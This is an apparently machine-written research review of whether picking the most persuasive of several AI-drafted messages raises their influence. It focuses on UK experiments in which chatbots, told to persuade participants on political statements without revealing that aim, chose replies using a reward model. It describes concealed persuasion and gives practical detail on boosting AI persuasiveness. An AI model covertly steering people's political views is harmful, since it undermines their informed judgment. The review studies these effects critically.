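# Does selecting AI-written messages by predicted persuasiveness increase their influence?

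## How messages are generated, scored and selected, and how the gain is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write text that aims to change a reader's mind. A sender can have a model write several messages, estimate how persuasive each would be, and send only the one with the highest estimate. This is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of messages to choose from. Engineers use the same method in mathematics and programming, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the default way to improve a model's output without retraining it. There is a large literature on whether AI can persuade people, but answers so far differ a good deal on the narrower question of how much selection adds to what the same model would achieve with a single message.

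In one example from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, a user writes that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than their colleagues. A model reads the post and drafts 16 replies. One might warn that unequal pay breeds resentment, and another might argue for raising every teacher's pay. In the procedure described in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a second model then compares the drafts in pairs in a knockout tournament. After 15 comparisons over four rounds, one reply remains, and a semi-automated account posts only that reply under the user's opinion.

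Each of the 16 drafts is a candidate, and whatever ranks them is the selector.

### Three kinds of selector

Developers train a reward model to predict how a message will change readers' opinions, using past messages and the opinion changes that followed them. The model then scores new candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 56,283 conversations and used it to choose each of a chatbot's replies from 12 or 20 candidates.

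An LLM judge is a general-purpose model instructed to pick the more persuasive text, like the second model in the Reddit case, and it has no such record to learn from. The judge in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), for example, is told to choose an opening claim by its tone, clarity, emotional impact, word choice and call to action. These criteria reflect the designers' idea of what persuades, and the judge's accuracy is limited by that idea and by the model's own grasp of rhetoric. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that LLM judgements are cheaper and more plentiful than human feedback, and that they correlate fairly well with human judgements of persuasiveness. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 72% of argument pairs, while two individual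 raters agreed with each other on only 56%. But these raters were judging which argument seemed more persuasive, which doesn't require that either argument changed their opinion.

The remaining option is to show each candidate to a sample of readers, measure their opinions and keep the candidate with the largest effect. Marketers routinely do this with slogans and call it A/B testing. This measures the effect directly, while the other two selectors try to predict it. It needs many readers, so it suits messages meant for a large audience. It can't pick a reply for a single Reddit user, who would have to read each of the 16 candidates without being influenced by the others.

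These selectors choose among candidate messages without changing them, whereas the other methods of making AI more persuasive affect how the messages are written. Prompting gives the writing model different instructions, and training changes the model itself, for instance by having it imitate successful conversations. Personalization usually means telling the model something about the reader, such as age or politics, although a selector can also use that information to choose. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, does not include selection among its five factors behind an LLM system's persuasiveness: the form of interaction, the model's scale and capability, disclosure that an AI is the author, the prompt, and personalization. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues count their reward model as a form of "post-training", a term that normally implies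 a change to the writing model, but their reward model only sorted what the writing model had already produced.

### Measuring influence, and against what

In most experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, read a message or talk with an AI, then rate their agreement again. The persuasive effect is their average final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points (pp). If the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 pp. Participants are assigned to groups at random, so other influences on their answers, such as second thoughts or a careless first click, affect both groups equally on average and cancel out.

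An effect of 8 pp is an average shift on an opinion scale. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or a tenth of them by 80, so the average does not show how many people changed sides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports both the average shift and the share who changed sides. Its AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 pp more than elite competitive debaters did. Separately, 48% of the people who had opposed the AI's position before the conversation supported it afterwards. On ChangeMyView, the measure is the delta, which a user awards to a comment that changed their view. The share of comments with deltas cannot be converted into points on an opinion scale.

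The measured gain also depends on the comparison, and studies use three kinds. Many compare the AI's message with no message or with a chat about something neutral. The difference is the combined persuasive effect of the model, prompt, format and any selector.

Other studies compare the AI message with a human one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found seven eligible studies of this type, with 17,422 participants. In the first experiment of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI beat randomly recruited laypeople by 8.2 percentage points and elite debaters by 4.6. In their second, a version of the AI that had to write at human length and speed did no better than coached debaters. An AI's lead can therefore grow or disappear depending on the human opponent and the rules of the exchange, even when its method of selecting messages doesn't change.

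Isolating the effect of selection requires comparing selected messages with unselected ones from the same model, written under the same prompt and with the same information about the reader. Some participants receive the selector's top-ranked candidate and others receive an unselected one. The selection gain is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. The Reddit experiment compared its selected replies with human comments and had no group that received unselected AI replies. A no-message group is not strictly necessary, because its average cancels out when one persuasive effect is subtracted from the other, but the comparison message must be an ordinary draft. Comparing the top-ranked candidate with the bottom-ranked one is a good test of whether a selector works at all, but it overstates what a user would gain from the selector.

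The gain from selection is hard to isolate because other changes can also make messages more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that an instruction to argue with facts and evidence raised the persuasive effect by 2.29 pp over a bare instruction to be persuasive. Researchers who introduced a selector and a better prompt together could easily attribute the prompt's effect to the selector. The same problem arises when selecting human persuaders. Before their main experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 persuasive conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth back. The selected workers then achieved a persuasive effect of 7.2 pp, against 4.7 pp for randomly recruited ones. Some of the 2.5 pp difference presumably reflects talent that the tournament detected, but the selected workers also had higher pay,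 larger prizes and three hours of practice, so the difference does not isolate the effect of selection.

The other obstacle is sample size. Suppose that answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for prior opinion. An experimenter would then need about 6,300 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 pp at the usual 5% significance level. A small study can therefore miss a real gain of this size.

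### How large a gain to expect

A short formula gives the likely size of the gain:

gain = m × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasive effects, in percentage points, and r is the correlation between the selector's scores and those true effects. The factor m depends only on the number of candidates, k. It is the largest of k random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, averaged over many repetitions.

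The derivation starts by standardizing the selector's scores, so that an average candidate scores 0 and a candidate one standard deviation above average scores 1. If scores and true effects jointly follow a normal distribution, a candidate with score z has an expected effect of the average plus r × s × z. Here r is the fraction of the score difference, in standard deviations, that carries over to the expected effect, and it equals 1 for a perfect selector. The highest of k standard normal scores is m on average, so the candidate the selector keeps has an expected effect of the average plus r × s × m. An unselected message has the average effect, so the expected gain from selection is m × r × s. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, a paper about choosing among computer programs, and note that it is the breeder's equation of quantitative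 genetics. Under that equation, a farmer who breeds only from the best animals makes progress in proportion to the intensity of selection, its accuracy and the spread among the animals.

For example, if the true effects of 16 candidate replies have a standard deviation of 2 pp and the selector's scores correlate with them at 0.3, then m is about 1.77 and the gain is 1.77 × 0.3 × 2, or about 1.06 pp. Doubling the number of candidates to 32 raises the gain only to about 1.24 pp.

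| Candidates (k) | m | Gain if r = 0.3 and s = 2 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 pp |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 pp |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.85 pp |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.98 pp |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 pp |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.12 pp |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.24 pp |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few candidates. Lee and colleagues calculate that increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 1,024 multiplies m by only 2.3. By contrast, doubling r or s doubles the gain.

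The selector's quality thus matters far more than the number of drafts. Under the same assumptions, r also determines the share of pairs in which the selector prefers the truly better candidate, which is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. An r of 0.3 therefore corresponds to being right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lee and colleagues compare a selector that is right on 61.5% of pairs (r = 0.35) with one that is right on 79.4% (r = 0.80). The weaker one needs 907 candidates to match what the stronger one achieves with 8.

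The gain is zero if all the candidates are equally persuasive (s = 0), however good the selector is. It is also zero if the scores carry no information about the true effects (r = 0), because selecting by score is then no better than picking at random. If the scores are negatively correlated with the true effects, the selected messages will be less persuasive on average than messages picked at random.

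Both quantities describe candidate messages for the same occasion. A reward model may predict only that people shift more on obscure policies than on familiar ones. Its predictions would then correlate with opinion change across a whole dataset but be useless for choosing among 16 replies to one post, because all 16 concern the same policy. Similarly, s is the spread in the messages' effects. Participants' answers vary much more, mostly because of differences between people.

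The formula also gives the expected gain from testing the candidates on people. If answers scatter by 20 points, as before, and 100 readers see each of the 16 candidates, each measured effect has a standard error of 2 pp. That is as large as the true spread, so r is about 0.71 and the expected gain about 2.5 pp. With 400 readers per candidate, or 6,400 in all, r rises to 0.89 and the expected gain to about 3.2 pp. Both gains are well above the 1.06 pp in the example. However, the test overstates the winner's lead, because the winner is selected partly by luck. With 100 readers per candidate, its measured lead over the average candidate would be about 5 pp, twice the true one. Measuring the actual gain therefore requires testing the winner again on fresh readers.

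### Where the formula can fail

The derivation assumes candidate messages are independent draws, each gets a single fixed score, and scores and effects are jointly normal. Real selection departs from these assumptions in several ways.

A knockout tournament picks a winner without scoring the candidates. Lee and colleagues show that if the best candidate wins each match with probability p, it wins all four rounds of a 16-candidate tournament with probability p⁴. At p = 0.6 that is 13%, compared with 6% for a random pick. The calculation is a little pessimistic, because the best candidate should win more often than the better candidate in an average pair, and a tournament that misses the best candidate may still return a good one.

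A message can also persuade most readers more than another does and still have a smaller average effect. If one message moves every reader by 3 points and another moves 51% of readers by 4 points and the rest not at all, the second is more persuasive for a majority of readers, but its average effect is just over 2 points. Experiments compare average effects, so a judge that correctly predicts which message most people would find more persuasive can still choose the wrong one.

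The normality assumption matters most at the top of the ranking, where selection takes place. With 16 candidates, the winner comes from the top tenth of the selector's score distribution about 81% of the time. Gui and colleagues examine how different patterns of error affect selection. If the selector's errors follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to true quality, adding candidates never hurts. If large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, extreme scores are mostly mistakes, and with enough candidates the chosen one is no better than average. If the errors are largest for the worst candidates, selection can do worse than choosing at random. In their data, which came from tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics and programming, failures of this type were rare and all occurred in code generation. Persuasion has no such answers to check against, so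 it would be harder to detect a selector that overrates some impressive-looking but ineffective kind of message.

The formula describes the choice of a single message. A chatbot that selects every reply chooses again at each turn, from candidates that depend on what the person has just written. The gains from these choices don't necessarily add up, because if the second reply has already convinced someone, the fifth can add little. For a conversation, the formula is best used as a guide to what the gain depends on, and the size of the gain has to be measured in experiments.

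### Three views of the gain

The disagreement is largely about how big r and s are in practice.

One view is that selection adds a lot, because in the UK experiments a reward model raised the persuasive effect of chat-tuned models (openly available models with only generic conversation training) by 2.32 percentage points. Another is that it adds little to a capable model, because the average gain was only 0.63 percentage points for developer-trained models, which companies had already trained extensively before release, possibly because their candidate messages are too similar. A third is that selection helps when the selector chooses for each person separately, since messages that are equally persuasive on average may differ widely in their effect on a particular reader.

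## The view that selection adds much, and the UK experiments behind it

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, provides the best evidence for a large gain. It reports three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. They tested the same models with and without a reward model to select messages, and selection made two chat-tuned models about a third more persuasive.

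### The design

The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The three studies had 76,977 completed participations from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. People new to each study first wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and those who wrote nothing coherent could not continue. The survey software then gave each participant a randomly chosen political statement. The studies used 707 statements in total, including one that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

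Participants gave the statement three ratings from 0 to 100: how far they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The measure of opinion is the average of the three, with the "bad idea" rating reversed. After explaining their view in writing, participants talked with a model that had been instructed to persuade them to agree with the statement without revealing that aim. They could stop after two turns or continue for up to ten, and the fee was fixed, yet the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they gave the same three ratings. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as pets or e-books.

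Study 1 supplied the conversations used to train the selector. Study 2, in March and April 2025, tested it on chat-tuned and developer-trained models, and Study 3 tested it on developer-trained models only. The case for a large gain therefore rests on the 19,337 conversations in Study 2 with two chat-tuned models.

### How the reward model learned and chose

Hackenburg and colleagues made the reward model by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o further on 56,283 conversations, so that it would predict how far a participant's opinion would move. They describe these in the main text as conversations with GPT-4o, but in the supplement as the complete chat data from Study 1. The second description fits the numbers better. Study 1 had only about 33,000 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o and about 49,000 across all models, so the training set presumably also contained some of the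 control group's neutral chats.

The researchers turned each conversation into several training examples, consisting of the first turn alone, the first two turns, the first three, and so on. All the examples from a conversation had the same target, which was the persuasive impact at the end of the whole conversation. The reward model thus learned to predict the outcome of a conversation while it was still going on.

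This target is very noisy. All pieces of a conversation share its single outcome, so an excellent reply counts as part of a failure if the conversation failed for other reasons. The noise averages out only over thousands of conversations. To keep the model from memorizing this noise, the researchers also had it predict, from the same pieces, whether the participant had marked the latest message with a thumbs up, what the participant wrote next, and how the participant later rated the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strong arguments and empathy.

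In Study 2, the writing model produced 12 candidate replies to each message from the participant. The reward model predicted the final opinion change for each candidate, given the conversation so far, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest prediction. Participants sent about five messages on average, so a typical conversation involved about 60 drafts and 60 predictions within a few minutes. Study 3 used 20 candidates per reply.

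The method selected one reply at a time. The reward model had been trained on conversations in which nobody selected the later replies, so its score for a candidate in effect predicted where the conversation would end if ordinary drafts followed. The method could not favor a sequence of replies, such as a question whose answer would allow a stronger argument two turns later, unless that pattern had already worked in the ordinary conversations of Study 1.

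### What the paper means by post-training

Hackenburg and colleagues count selection as "post-training", but it doesn't change the writing model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Public accounts of the study blur this difference between selection and training. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which employs several of the researchers, attributes the gains to "post-training on validated examples of persuasive conversations" and gives the reward model as its example. In a University of Oxford press release, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, lead researcher Kobi Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. In the condition behind this claim, only the selector, a version of GPT-4o, had any training on persuasion, but a reader would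 conclude that someone had trained a small model to persuade and that it could now do so on its own.

Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems from small open models and so get around the safeguards on proprietary ones. A laptop can run the small model that writes the messages, but the tested system also needed a fine-tuned proprietary model to select each reply, and tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants for training. Their inference would hold if an openly available model could select replies nearly as well, which these experiments did not test.

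### Results for the chat-tuned models

The two writing models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, open-weight models from Meta with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The researchers took the versions without Meta's conversation training and trained them on 100,000 generic chats. They then tested two methods of increasing persuasiveness, selection by the reward model and fine-tuning on successful conversations. Each model was tested with neither method, with each method alone, and with both.

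| Writing model | Persuasive effect without selection | With selection | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-tuned | 5.93 pp | 8.97 pp | 3.04 pp |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also fine-tuned on successful conversations | 6.72 pp | 9.07 pp | 2.35 pp |
| Llama 3.1 405B, chat-tuned | 7.64 pp | 9.76 pp | 2.12 pp |
| Llama 3.1 405B, also fine-tuned on successful conversations | 7.81 pp | 9.93 pp | 2.12 pp |

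Across all the arms, selection added 2.32 pp (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75) to an average effect of 7.3 pp without it. It increased the effect by a similar amount in all four comparisons. The reward model was trained on data from Study 1 and tested on new conversations in Study 2, so the estimated gain is free of the bias that arises when the same data are used both to select the best option and to measure its advantage.

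Fine-tuning on successful conversations added only 0.26 pp, with an interval of −0.17 to 0.69 that includes zero. Selection helped about as much with fine-tuning as without it, with no detectable interaction between the two methods.

The contrast is notable because both methods used data from Study 1. For the fine-tuning, the researchers dropped the conversations of the six least persuasive models. They then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from the issue, the participant's initial opinion and personal characteristics, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the participant had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They trained the models to imitate 9,270 of these conversations.

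Chance probably explains much of the failure. The standard errors in Study 2 imply that individual answers scatter by about 15 points after adjustment for prior opinion. If the true effects of conversations have a standard deviation of 2 pp, one participant's answer correlates with the true effect at only about 0.13. The top quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the conversations that look most successful would really be only about 0.3 pp better than average (1.27 × 0.13 × 2). Most of them would be ordinary conversations with people whose opinions happened to change a lot. A reward model can learn from the unsuccessful conversations too, and pool evidence about similar replies across the whole dataset.

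The experiment also put fine-tuning at a slight disadvantage. Models without fine-tuning received one of eight prompts at random, seven of which described a strategy such as storytelling or arguing from evidence. The fine-tuned models received no strategy. In Study 2, the eight prompts together were about 0.5 pp more persuasive than the bare instruction to be persuasive, so the gain from fine-tuning might have been nearer to 0.7 pp if both groups had received the same kind of prompt. That is still less than a third of the gain from selection. The flaw doesn't affect the gain from selection, because each selected arm had an unselected counterpart with the same kind of prompt.

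### Where the 51% comes from

Hackenburg and colleagues state in their abstract that post-training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". The figure comes from one condition in Section 2.4 of the supplement, the 8B model with selection and without fine-tuning (8.97 / 5.93 = 1.51). The increases in the other three comparisons are 35%, 28% and 27%, and the pooled gain is 32% of the pooled baseline.

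The 51% figure is the best of four results and came from the weakest model. That model's low starting point inflates the percentage; the same 3.04 pp gain would have increased GPT-4o's effect by about 36%. The estimate is also fairly imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.0 to 4.1 pp from about 1,600 participants in each arm. The small model gained more on average than the large one (2.7 against 2.1 pp), but chance could easily produce that difference. The Oxford release attributes the 51% to "supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling" together, though the condition involved no fine-tuning on successful conversations.

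Even so, the rise from about 6 to about 9 pp is large compared with the gains from other ways of making a model more persuasive. Without selection, the 405B model was only 1.71 pp more persuasive than the 8B model, though training it took about 50 times as much computation. Selecting among the 8B model's own drafts added 3.04 pp. Averaged over both models, selection added as much as the most effective prompt, which asks for facts and evidence, and about five times as much as personalization, which added 0.43 pp on average.

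Hackenburg and colleagues add that selection made the 8B model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In Study 2, that version had an effect of 8.55 pp without selection, against 8.97 pp for the small model with selection, a difference too small to show which was more persuasive. But the small model's system also used GPT-4o as its selector. Someone with access to GPT-4o could have used it to write the replies, provided it would produce them, and achieved about the same effect without training a reward model. Frontier models also improved quickly, and OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.76 pp in Study 3 without selection.

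### Whether the unselected arm is a fair control

Within each pair of arms, the software randomly assigned participants to the selected or the unselected version. Both versions used the same writing model, drew from the same 697 statements and the same mix of prompts, and used information about the participant in half of the conversations. In the unselected version, the model wrote one reply and sent it, so participants saw an ordinary draft. Measuring the gain from selection requires comparing selected messages with ordinary drafts, which few other experiments on AI persuasion have done.

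Longer conversations don't explain the gain either, since the conversations with selection were slightly shorter. Participants who talked with the chat-tuned 8B model sent an average of 4.8 messages with selection and 5.4 without it. For the 405B model, the averages were 5.1 and 5.4. Random assignment could not remove a possible difference in speed, because writing and scoring 12 drafts may have delayed the replies. A delay seems unlikely to make an argument more convincing, though it might explain why some people stopped sooner.

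The comparison measures the effect of selecting replies throughout a conversation, which limits what it implies about selecting a single message. Participants in the selected arms received about five selected replies. If the replies contributed equally and their effects added up, each selection raised the total effect by a little under half a percentage point. In the formula for the gain, 12 candidates give m = 1.63, so r × s would have to be about 0.28 pp per reply. A selector with r = 0.3 would achieve that if the candidates' true effects had a standard deviation of just under 1 pp. These requirements are modest, which makes the 2.32 pp result easier to believe. But someone who selects a single post or advertisement shouldn't expect the whole gain unless the candidates differ much more than successive replies in a chat do.

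### Dropouts and the sample

Some participants left after being assigned to an arm and never gave a final opinion. If selected replies drove away people who disliked being argued with, selection would look more persuasive than it was. In Study 2, 2.7% of participants left this way. Excluding the fine-tuned arms, the rate for the 405B model was 2.5% without selection and 2.8% with it, and the rate for the 8B model was 2.8% without it and 3.7% with it. Dropout did not differ significantly among the four arms for each model.

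Dropout can't plausibly account for the result. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that everyone who left had kept their initial opinion, the selection gain fell from 2.32 to 2.22 pp, and the 8B model's improvement from 51% to 50%. To eliminate the gain in the 8B arm with the most dropouts, the 3.7% who left would have had to finish about 80 points lower on the 100-point scale than comparable people who stayed.

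The sample is a more serious limitation. Prolific users are not representative of the British public, and these participants had passed a writing test and were being paid to be attentive. Hackenburg and colleagues report that weighting their key analyses to match the census by age, sex and education did not substantively change the results. However, the weighted results in the supplement cover only how a model's size relates to its persuasiveness, and they exclude every condition with a selector. The researchers' other defence applies more directly. Earlier work found that treatment effects among crowd workers correlate strongly with those in nationally representative samples, so comparisons between treatments should carry over even where absolute effects do not.

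That argument applies fairly well to a selection gain, because the gain is a difference between two groups from the same pool. If Prolific users are easier to persuade overall, both groups' effects rise, and much of the bias may cancel. The estimate could still mislead if selection affects Prolific users differently from other people. For example, the selector tends to pick replies with more factual claims, and these may work better on people who are paid to read them than on people who would skim.

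### Is the gain a lower bound?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that their result is probably a lower bound on what such a selector can achieve. Each conversation had a fixed prompt, which the writing model used for all 12 candidates. The selector might therefore choose among 12 stories or among 12 collections of evidence, but never between a story and a statistic. The researchers used one prompt per conversation to measure what selection adds beyond prompting, but this narrowed the range of candidates. They expect a selector that could choose across prompts to do better.

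The formula supports the direction of this inference, because a wider spread of true effects (a larger s) means a larger gain. The size of the improvement can be estimated from the eight prompts in Study 2, whose average effects had a standard deviation of about 1 pp. If the whole conversation is treated, for simplicity, as a single choice among 12, a gain of 2.32 pp implies that r × s, the spread that the selector can predict, is 2.32 / 1.63, or about 1.42 pp. If the selector could also recognize the differences between prompts perfectly, the combined spread would be the square root of 1.42² + 1², or about 1.74 pp, and the gain would be 1.63 × 1.74, or about 2.8 pp. Under these generous assumptions, choosing across prompts would add about 0.5 pp.

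But a sender could simply use the best prompt every time. In Study 2, the prompt that asks for facts and evidence was about 1.6 pp more persuasive than the average of the eight. If selection still added 2.3 pp on top of that, the total would be 3.9 pp above the average prompt, compared with 2.8 pp for a selector choosing among replies from all eight. With mixed prompts, most of the 12 drafts would come from weaker ones. The result is therefore a plausible lower bound for a sender who doesn't know which prompt works best, but much less obviously so for one who does.

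This calculation could be wrong for two reasons. Selection may add less under the evidence prompt if it usually helps partly by picking out the few fact-filled replies that other prompts produce. The fine-tuned arms are weak evidence against this, since they had no strategy prompts for the selector to correct and still gained about 2.2 pp. On the other hand, the best approach may change during a conversation, and only a selector with candidates of every kind could exploit that. Study 2 included a prompt that described several strategies and let the writing model switch between them. It was 1.73 pp more persuasive than the bare instruction, against 2.05 pp for the evidence prompt, so flexibility alone brought no advantage. A selector trained on outcomes might choose between strategies better than the writing model did.

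The argument about prompts also leaves out the choice of writing models, which probably raised the estimate. Generic chat training left the Llama models with much room to improve. Study 1 indicates how much, because it included two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B. The version that the researchers chat-tuned themselves had a persuasive effect of 6.26 pp, while the version that Alibaba had trained for conversation reached 8.68 pp. Ordinary commercial training, with no selector and no persuasion data from these experiments, was associated with an improvement of 2.42 pp, about as much as selection gave the Llama models. A sender who downloads a developer's finished chat model may already have much of that benefit, leaving less for selection to add.

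## The view that selection adds little to a capable model

Selection added much less when Hackenburg and colleagues also tried it on models that companies had already trained for conversation. Pooled over two experiments, it added 0.63 percentage points to an average effect of 9.8, an increase of about 6%, compared with 32% for the chat-tuned Llama models. On this view, anyone with access to a good commercial model gets nearly all of its persuasive power from a single ordinary draft, and would gain more from a better prompt or a newer model than from ranking drafts.

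### Results for developer-trained models

In Study 2, 4,052 participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4.5 or August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model chose the replies for about half of the participants. Selection changed the average effect by −0.08 pp (95% interval −1.05 to 0.88). Study 3 was over four times as large, with 17,834 participants in the equivalent arms, and used 20 candidates per reply instead of 12. It dropped GPT-3.5 and added the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and a test version of xAI's Grok-3. Selection added 0.80 pp (0.33 to 1.26) in this study.

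| Study and writing model | Participants without / with selection | Effect without selection | Effect with selection | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, GPT-3.5 | 668 / 680 | 8.38 pp | 8.09 pp | −0.29 pp |
| Study 2, GPT-4o (August 2024) | 691 / 655 | 8.55 pp | 8.40 pp | −0.15 pp |
| Study 2, GPT-4.5 | 689 / 669 | 11.44 pp | 11.50 pp | +0.06 pp |
| Study 3, GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2,611 / 2,660 | 8.62 pp | 8.89 pp | +0.27 pp |
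| Study 3, Grok-3 | 974 / 994 | 9.05 pp | 9.66 pp | +0.61 pp |
| Study 3, GPT-4o (March 2025) | 2,686 / 2,662 | 11.76 pp | 12.74 pp | +0.98 pp |
| Study 3, GPT-4.5 | 2,625 / 2,622 | 10.51 pp | 11.78 pp | +1.27 pp |

The pooled estimate of 0.63 percentage points (0.21 to 1.05) weights each study by its precision, which gives Study 3 about four fifths of the weight. The two studies' estimates differ, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine. The extra candidates in Study 3 explain almost none of the difference, since going from 12 to 20 candidates should raise a gain by only about 15%.

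The estimates in individual rows are even less certain. In Study 3, the margin of error is nearly 0.9 pp for the GPT models and about 1.4 pp for Grok-3. The gains for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o are distinguishable from zero and the other two are not, but chance could explain the differences among the four gains. The results therefore don't show that selection works on GPT-4.5 and fails on Grok-3.

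Dropout matters a little more here than it did for the Llama models. In Study 2, 4.1% of participants left before giving a final opinion when the reward model chose the replies, compared with 2.8% when it did not. Correcting for dropout as in the Llama comparison lowered the pooled gain only to 0.56 pp, still clearly above zero.

Study 2 would have detected a true gain of 0.80 pp only a little more than a third of the time, so its null result for the OpenAI models is weak evidence that selection does nothing. It is much stronger evidence that selection adds less to these models than to the Llama models. The experiment tested both groups with the same statements, reward model and number of candidates, and the top of the interval for the OpenAI models, 0.88 pp, is less than half the lowest plausible value for Llama, 1.89 pp. Low power can explain why Study 2 found no gain where Study 3 found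 a small one, but not why selection added 2.32 pp to the Llama models and almost nothing to the OpenAI models.

### Similar candidates

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developer-trained models may write more consistent replies, which would leave less variation for the reward model to select from. Companies train their chat models to give answers that people rate highly, which plausibly makes separate drafts of the same reply more alike. The chat-tuned Llama models were tuned on only 100,000 generic conversations, so their drafts may have varied more in quality.

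On this view, s in the formula for the gain, the spread of the candidates' true effects, is small. The experiments don't measure s, but their results imply a value for r × s, the part of the spread that the selector can predict. For the chat-tuned models, r × s was about 1.42 pp. For the developer-trained models in Study 3, where 20 candidates give m = 1.87, it was 0.80 / 1.87, or about 0.43 pp, less than a third as much.

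Both figures count each conversation as one choice, although the reward model selected a message at every turn. This simplification doesn't change their ratio if the two groups' conversations are about equally long.

If 0.43 pp is roughly right, even a thousand candidates per reply (m = 3.24) would produce a gain of only about 1.4 pp, well below what the Llama models gained from 12 candidates.

A low r × s could equally come from a low r, since the selector may fail to identify the better drafts. To support their explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues plot the average standard deviation of the reward model's scores for each writing model. This evidence is relevant, but it can't distinguish a low r from a low s. If the reward model is well calibrated, so that a predicted difference of 1 pp corresponds on average to a real difference of 1 pp, the standard deviation of its scores is exactly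 r × s. Drafts therefore receive similar scores when they are equally persuasive or when the reward model can't predict which is more persuasive. Measuring how much their effects really differ would require showing the competing drafts to people.

The replies provide some indirect support for this view. Selection increased the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation by 1.15 for the Llama models, but by only 0.32 for the developer-trained models in Study 3. At least on this measure, selection changed the developer-trained models' replies less.

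Such uniformity would apply to drafts written under a single prompt, but drafts from several prompts would vary more. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation when its prompt asked for facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

A related possibility, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that selection helps mainly by avoiding bad drafts. Study 1, which supplied the reward model's training data, included models whose persuasive effects ranged from 1.24 pp for the smallest to 8.70 pp for the largest Llama. A reward model trained on that mixture could easily learn to recognize weak replies. If a chat-tuned model writes a few weak replies in every 12 and a commercial model hardly ever does, the same selector would help the first a good deal and the second very little, even if their best drafts were equally good.

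These results fit a division by type of training better than a division by capability. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and by the paper's estimates its training took about a fifteenth of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B. Without selection, the two were about equally persuasive in Study 2, at 8.38 and 7.64 pp. Yet selection added 2.12 pp to the large Llama model and nothing detectable to GPT-3.5, where the margin of error of about 1.7 pp rules out a gain that large. "Capable" is therefore a loose label for the models that gained little, all of which a company had trained for conversation. The experiments did not test selection on both the developer's own version and a chat-tuned version of the same model, which would isolate the effect of this training.

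### Unfamiliar writers and a ceiling on persuasion

The pattern of gains can't be explained by the reward model being worse at judging replies from models missing from its training data. If that were the reason, selection should have helped most with the models that supplied the most data. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o supplied about two thirds of the persuasive conversations in Study 1, where the training data came from, but it gained only 0.27 pp in Study 3 and nothing in Study 2. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o supplied none and had the largest gains among the developer-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B supplied about 2% and gained 3.04 pp. Unfamiliarity could still have reduced some of the gains, including GPT-4.5's.

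A ceiling on persuadability would also produce small gains, because a model that already moves people almost as far as a ten-minute conversation can has little room to improve. But there is no sign of a ceiling near 10 pp. In Study 3, the two models that were already the most persuasive gained the most, the opposite of what a ceiling would produce, although the differences could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from a starting point at which Llama gained 2 pp.

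Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what happens when a sender combines every method they tested. They trained a statistical model to predict the persuasive effect of each combination of writing model, prompt, personalization and post-training. They then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, taking each prediction from a version of the statistical model that was not trained on that conversation. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed, it was 26.1 pp. Conversations could clearly move participants further than any of the developer-trained models did on average, with or without selection.

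The main remaining explanations are that the drafts are too similar in persuasiveness for any selector to help, or that this reward model doesn't distinguish between good drafts that differ in persuasiveness. A better reward model could achieve a larger gain only in the second case.

### Selection beside the other levers

The case against selection also depends on the sender's alternatives, most of which the UK experiments tested on the same scale.

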